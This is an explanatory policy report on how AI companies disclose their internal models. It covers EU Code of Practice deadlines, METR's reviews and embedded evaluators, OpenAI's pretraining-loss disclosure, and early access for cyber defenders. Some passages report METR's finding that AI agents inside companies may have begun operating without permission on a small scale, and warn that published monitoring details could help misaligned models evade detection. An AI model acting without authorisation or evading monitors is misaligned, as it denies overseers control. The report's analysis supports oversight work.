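| Notification under Article 52 | Within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of the provider learning that it will |
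| Framework, with forecasts | Complete within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market; sent within five business days of completion |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of completing an update; at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

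A signatory can deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report, which has to contain only its reasons for accepting the risks (Measure 7.2) and any changes in the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). Officials might therefore wait until three weeks after launch to read how staff have used the model, what the evaluations found and what the company plans next.

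The six-monthly updates will matter little while companies release models quickly. At the pace of OpenAI's two Astra models, a new model brings a new report before the old one is due for an update. The updates would matter more if releases slowed down, but the Code exempts a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. A company could therefore leave its public model unchanged and use much stronger ones internally without owing a six-monthly update.

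Other events can still trigger an update, such as a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, or a material change in how the company uses the model. These triggers help only if the company recognises that its earlier reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires, but the public may not receive even a summary. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published summary of a Model Report must include general descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish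 a summary if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe.

The law behind the Code helps explain this condition. The Code bases this part on Articles 53 and 55, and the four duties that CSET lists under Article 55 concern managing risk rather than informing the public. Publication is therefore one possible way to reduce a risk, and a company has to publish only when that would help.

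Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to be candid. If competitors could read a company's research plans for the next six months, its lawyers would remove most of the useful detail. But CSET objects that the limited disclosure "significantly reduces" public scrutiny of what companies do. This objection is strongest for warnings that would help people prepare. For example, a hospital deciding how soon to replace its old software would benefit from a rough forecast of AI hacking ability, and publishing one need not reveal how to build the model. Under the Code, the hospital would probably have to wait for the Commission or the company to tell it.

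### Does the Act cover a model that never leaves the company?

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells a model in the EU eventually has to account for it. Whether the Act also covers models that a company keeps for its own staff is disputed. The question matters more now that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out arguments on both sides and considers the question open.

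The Commission interprets a provider's duties broadly. It told Soares that they run from "the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code's signatories likewise agree to manage risks during development and after release, and to proceed with the "use" of a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

Several parts of the Act support this reading. The Act covers companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and some outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An American company whose engineers in an EU office worked with an unreleased model might fall under the Act. These provisions apply to AI systems, which consist of a model and the software around it, so they don't settle how the Act treats the model alone. Recital 97, part of the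 Act's explanatory introduction, exempts some models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles leave out.

The narrow reading starts from the Act's legal form, which Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. If a company never offers the model to anyone, it is hard to say what the product is. The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers argued in October that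 the exemption for research put the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic out of the AI Office's reach.

Article 2(6) is a poor fit for most frontier models because of the words "sole purpose". A company that also uses its model to answer legal questions or write customer software, or that plans to sell it, has a purpose beyond science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper written for machine-learning researchers, warns that the Act often fails to account for how AI research works in practice, so even people who consider their work research may not be exempt. The exemption is much more plausible for a model used only to help build the next one, so it could cover the use that most worries people concerned about AI speeding up its own development.

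The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may bring the first official answer. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. But the Hugging Face attack involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale that July. The Commission might be able to build a case around GPT-5.6 Sol and leave the harder question of the unreleased model for later.

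Even if the broad reading prevailed, the Code would still have a gap. Companies would clearly have to assess the risks of purely internal models and report serious incidents. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so the report for a model that stays internal would have no due date. The AI Office would have to request the information itself, and the Article 52 notification might be its only sign that the model existed.

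## The case for published reports on internal models

The AI Office can ask for a report on a model that never leaves the company only if it knows the model exists. A company could solve this problem by publishing an internal capability report, which describes what its unreleased models can do and how it uses them. Supporters think society can follow AI progress without using the newest models, as long as companies describe them and outsiders can check the descriptions.

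Outsiders can even learn things from a report that they couldn't learn from the public models. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic included capability scores for models the company had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these scores rule out the explanation that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress had otherwise stayed the same. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that explanation. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

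The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that anyone needed the internal scores to see the change of pace. He finds the same change in Anthropic's public models in late 2025, and a similar one in OpenAI's models in 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for solving problems). Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain later. That would be much less alarming than AI speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while the evidence METR found most informative remains redacted.

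Even with the redactions, the study changed some outsiders' minds. Davidson (2026), who couldn't observe the work it covered, writes in *Updates from METR report* that he learned from it that AI was speeding up AI research much more than he had realised, and that he now expects full automation of that research sooner.

### What should a report contain?

California and EU laws leave much of the content of internal-use reports unspecified. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, proposes 15 questions in four categories. The table gives example questions, the risks of publishing the answers, and the suggested remedies.

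| Category | Example questions | Risk of publishing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? How do they score on tests of AI research skill? | Rivals learn the company's plans and may speed up their own research | Tell regulators first and publish later, or publish only rough figures |
| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Rivals copy useful methods, and weak supervision brings bad publicity | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
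| Safety measures | What safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to defeat them? | Attackers or misaligned models learn the weak points | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and for what? How does the company respond to worrying behaviour? | Companies avoid looking for problems they would have to publish | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

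One of the capability questions is what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to unreleased ones. This matters because a model can do much more when it works longer on each problem, so a benchmark score alone could understate what staff can do with it. A rising share would also suggest that the company was handing more of its research to AI.

The risks vary within each category. For example, a company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without helping anyone misuse it. It has to be more careful about the systems that detect misbehaviour, because a precise description could help an attacker get past them.

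Most of these remedies give information to regulators or auditors instead of the public, so a report that relied heavily on them would have the same limits as California's confidential summaries.

Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer all 15 questions, so they give priority to four. They most want companies to say how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures they use, what worrying behaviour they monitor and how they would respond, and what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews. People outside the company would learn what the model can do only from the first answer. A hospital's security team or a university planning its courses would get little from the other three.

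Charnock and colleagues, like Greenblatt, prefer regular reports to reports tied to releases. They recommend one every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They expect the main burden to be setting up the process, since companies already collect much of the information. Anthropic has already published some of it, such as the average fourfold gain in productivity reported by staff using Mythos Preview.

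The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has written a guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. It offers a single report format that would satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. A company would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. The report could usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. The public summary would omit most information about insider threats, such as employees misusing a model.

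A common format would save companies from writing three reports about the same model. It would also make it harder for a company to tell one regulator less than another, if the regulators compared reports. But the guide is mainly about showing that internal use is safe. A company could follow it closely and still tell people little about how soon similar capabilities might affect their jobs or computer security.

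### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, disclosed measurements of pretraining loss for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

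Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, one takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

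L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 0.7, the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 50%. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

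In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to the figures before a change in February 2026 and another to those after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the calculation, although it appears in OpenAI's chart.

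Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to cross that range at the older pace, but would need only about seven weeks at the newer one. This is useful warning that those capabilities may come soon, and people could not have worked it out by using ChatGPT.

But Pachocki also says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A bank that read Pachocki's post would learn that OpenAI had an unreleased model that predicted code better than any it sold, but not whether that model could break into the bank's systems.

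Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, so someone who followed only the loss would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

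People also disagree about why OpenAI's loss began to fall so quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sudden improvement was OpenAI catching up, and might not continue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

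Other measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented it in a note that had received less review than its usual reports. Raschka wants to see the loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

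Outsiders can debate these explanations publicly because OpenAI published the numbers, and within two weeks they had improved on the original chart. The company's customers could have used its models for years without learning any of this.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a figure that is easier to understand. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

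Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd thought this matched the results of other methods. But the published comparison covers only six months, and a share can't keep growing at that speed for long because it can't exceed 100%.

It is harder to know what it means for Claude to lead a piece of work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on AI judgments about AI. The figure also doesn't mean that Claude was responsible for a quarter of the company's breakthroughs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's November study, reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.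 Researchers had told METR of early signs that this might change soon.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but it was very unsure. This is compatible with the finding that people still made the important decisions, because AI could speed up research a great deal by doing the routine work between them.

Figures on how much code AI writes are even harder to interpret. Suppose researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, and need both in fixed proportions. If AI did all the coding instantly, they could spend all their time on the other work, and their output would at most double. A company that reported much more than twice as much code might have sped up the other work too, or might be writing code it didn't need. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from Anthropic's published code figures how much its research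 had sped up, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. One reader said that, in their experience, making code easier to produce let a team test more product ideas but didn't help it find good ones more often.

Anthropic's estimate is useful despite all this, because it could show a change in direction early. If the share stopped rising for a year, people who expect AI to take over research soon would have to explain why. The estimate can show such a change only if Anthropic keeps measuring the share in the same way and publishing the result.

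### What happens when outsiders check

Outside reviewers can add to a company's own risk reporting, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both unredacted and redacted drafts, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public.

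The next year METR found serious problems in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

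It accepted the conclusion anyway, because better evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. That absence is evidence only because the public could use the model, so a reviewer of a model kept inside the company would not have it.

METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models at four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then asked which private details it could include in the public report.

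METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to stop them. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, but made only minor changes for accuracy or to add information. But the companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through without the public being told.

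METR was frank about how much it depended on the companies' goodwill, and one reader of its summary commented that METR was the more dependent side. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusion. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers could not tell which of the four was the most careful.

Still, the same people examined four companies for the report and reached a conclusion about all of them, which a set of company statements could not do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model when it is released. Checking models only at release would have missed some of those that METR examined.

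### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, METR often worked on weaker terms. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, METR relied mainly on test scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic and an interview with one Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

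Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and they have company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

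Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

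OpenAI has brought in more organisations, while Anthropic has given one of them unusually broad access. Broad access seems better for finding problems nobody thought to ask about, because an evaluator with a fixed scope may never see the evidence. Having several evaluators helps if one of them is wrong or becomes too friendly with the company. METR works inside both companies, so it may notice when one describes a problem they share much more reassuringly than the other does. But METR might also make the same mistake in what it tells the public about both companies.

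The study of Anthropic's research speed shows that people inside a company can learn a lot but may be able to publish little of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

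One member of the team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier AI, and the companies they evaluate are trying to hire them, so conflicts like this will probably recur.

METR secured permission to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than a report with unmarked omissions, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence they can't see.

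Outside checks may soon spread to more companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, companies voluntarily committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and form internal safety teams (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

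The accord would bring in Nvidia and SpaceX, which took no part in METR's assessment of four companies. But hiring an auditor by a deadline is much easier than giving one access to everything that matters. The public will gain little from the promise if the auditor reports only to the company.

### Can the public rely on these reports?

Companies still choose what to measure. OpenAI chose prediction of its own code, and Anthropic chose ratings made by its own models. Neither figure is meaningless, but a company with several measures can publish the one that suits it.

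Shared measures would help, but they are harder to design than they look. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% probability. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is about 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each 50%, its average loss per token is about 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to test on.

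Pachocki also proposes using such measures to set common limits on loss and other measurements, which companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such limits would give companies a stronger reason to manipulate the figures. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. The loss might then look steady while the models kept improving.

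Asking companies the same questions can make their answers easier to compare. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outsiders finished safety-testing a model before staff began using it widely. The answers ranged from before, to partly before, to after. One company admitted that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, so direct questions can get unflattering answers from companies willing to respond.

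Companies can also stop publishing. Nothing obliges OpenAI to update its chart, and it would have the most to lose from an update just as it pulled ahead of its rivals, when outsiders would most want to see the figures. But one company's openness can put pressure on others. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own loss figures. On 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said he was "responding in kind", though he also listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. OpenAI's example had led Anthropic to publish figures that companies rarely share, without any new law.

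A company looking for investors may want to exaggerate how powerful its private models are, while one worried about regulation or competitors may want to play them down. These motives won't reliably cancel out, and a reader usually can't tell which was stronger when the company wrote the report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

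The public sentence was defensible, since the best estimate was below two, but a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement in November because METR had read the private version.

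Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be used against them if it turns out to be wrong. This argument is more convincing where the law penalises false statements, as SB 53 does. It is weaker for vague or selective statements, which may never turn out to be wrong, and it depends on somebody eventually seeing the evidence.

Congress could get the evidence without a company's permission. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's study. Legislators could then read what METR read, and Anthropic could ask them to keep its technical methods secret from competitors. But a company that expected a subpoena might share less with its evaluators, so Congress would do better to set the rules for access before the next study than to subpoena the results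 afterwards.

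## The case for early access for defenders

A bank can learn from a published report that an unreleased model is good at breaking into networks, but its security team needs the model itself to search the bank's software for flaws. Supporters of early access think defenders should get a dangerous model before attackers do, because an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find that flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere.

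### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the best-known account of why a head start might be enough. She points out that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper once someone has reached it. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

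This makes it very hard to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals permanently. Toner compares the situation to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead proposes using the delay as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still strengthen their defences. Postponing wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while, can lengthen the buffer. Recognising the danger earlier, through better tests and forecasts, can also lengthen it.

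Much of what she would do with the time doesn't require access to the model. Her examples for computer security include teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threat and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. But she also wants developers of security tools to use the best models before attackers have anything similar, and early access makes that possible.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, because AI might advance too quickly or a new technique might suddenly make criminals' existing models much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt in this way to AI systems that escape human control.

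### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises AI companies to use a similar approach called differential access. Companies would control who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

IAPS offers companies three approaches. For lower-risk abilities, it recommends "Promote Access", in which a company opens the ability to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt it. For medium-risk abilities, it recommends "Manage Access", in which a company controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority. "Deny by Default" is the most restrictive, but even there IAPS wants developers to find some way to favour defenders. For example, a company could run the model itself and share only the repairs.

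### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners. Most are large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, but they also include the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model.

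The partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching code for flaws and staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos model |
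|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 21 August | Anthropic's enterprise customers, through a scanning tool |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and pass vetting, in three tiers |

The June group added partners in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also admitted.

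In August Anthropic tried giving defenders Mythos 5's results without access to the model itself. Customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Offering only scans seems a promising way to reach small organisations, as they don't have to prove they could keep a dangerous model secure.

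### Trusted Access for Cyber

From the start, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admitted a broader range of people than Glasswing, which began with large organisations. OpenAI's programme accepts vetted companies and independent security professionals, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

The programme makes OpenAI's models less likely to refuse security work. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a customer guide from the technology company WWT, lists analysing malware and checking whether a patch works among the tasks the programme makes possible. Approved defenders could also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with enhanced security skills, and those in higher tiers got more access. OpenAI called its approach "controlled acceleration". By October Anthropic had moved towards the same design, with applications and tiers.

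Members of the IAPS team that coined "differential access" object in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where organisations need them most. A rural water company might pass the vetting but have no staff who could use the model.

### What the defenders found

Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

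Anthropic gave the first totals on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

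Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

### How many flaws have been fixed?

Outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the work. Anthropic keeps a public ledger in which each flaw first appears as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account.

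VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been the ledger's main critic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of the 2 November version by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after the software, and had not yet reported 193. The rest were 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries Anthropic had withdrawn. Excluding those, about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked fixed.

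Anthropic's own figure is a better measure of repairs than Garrity's. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) compares the two counts in *Glasswing*. The dashboard includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic, while Garrity used only the entries with the status "fixed".

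Neither number includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Those fixes may account for most of Glasswing's benefit, so the ledger alone doesn't show that the programme failed.

Still, the open-source record is poor. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers usually get 90 days before details become public, some fixes appear without an announcement, and the people making repairs were already overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

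Some of those reports didn't need a patch, because they were false alarms or duplicates. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings outside firms reviewed are real, but the firms reviewed only 6,376, about a sixth of all candidates. That figure also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Results were much worse at curl, a data transfer program built into a huge range of devices. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the outcomes of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. The project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Somebody at curl had to read every report, though one project's results can't establish the error rate across all projects.

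Garrity also doubts that the flaws matter much to attackers. He traced 442 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic, and found that attackers had used only two. But a programme that fixed flaws before attackers learned of them would produce the same result. And VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all flaws in that period.

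### Why finding flaws faster is not enough

Anthropic's totals for May and November show where the work piles up.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had. That estimate overstates the problem, since some reports are wrong and maintainers can patch the worst flaws first, but a model that found flaws faster would only lengthen the queue.

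Defenders' response time to a warning includes every step from checking the flaw to installing the patch. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still did most of the work in the later steps. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had been patched, so if the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

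Anthropic's own checking also slowed its reporting. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated in June that the company would need about 2.4 years to report everything it had found, and warned that attackers might find some of the flaws first. Anthropic then sped up, partly by sending more reports without an outside check. It had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports this way by November, some because maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers free scans to maintainers who sign up. This gets the information to maintainers sooner, but leaves more of the sorting to unpaid volunteers.

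Companies with paid staff can move much faster. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. It credited language models for finding so many (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, which took the year's total past 5,100 (Krebs 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. These totals show that a well-funded company can fix flaws about as fast as they are found, though they don't show how much Glasswing contributed.

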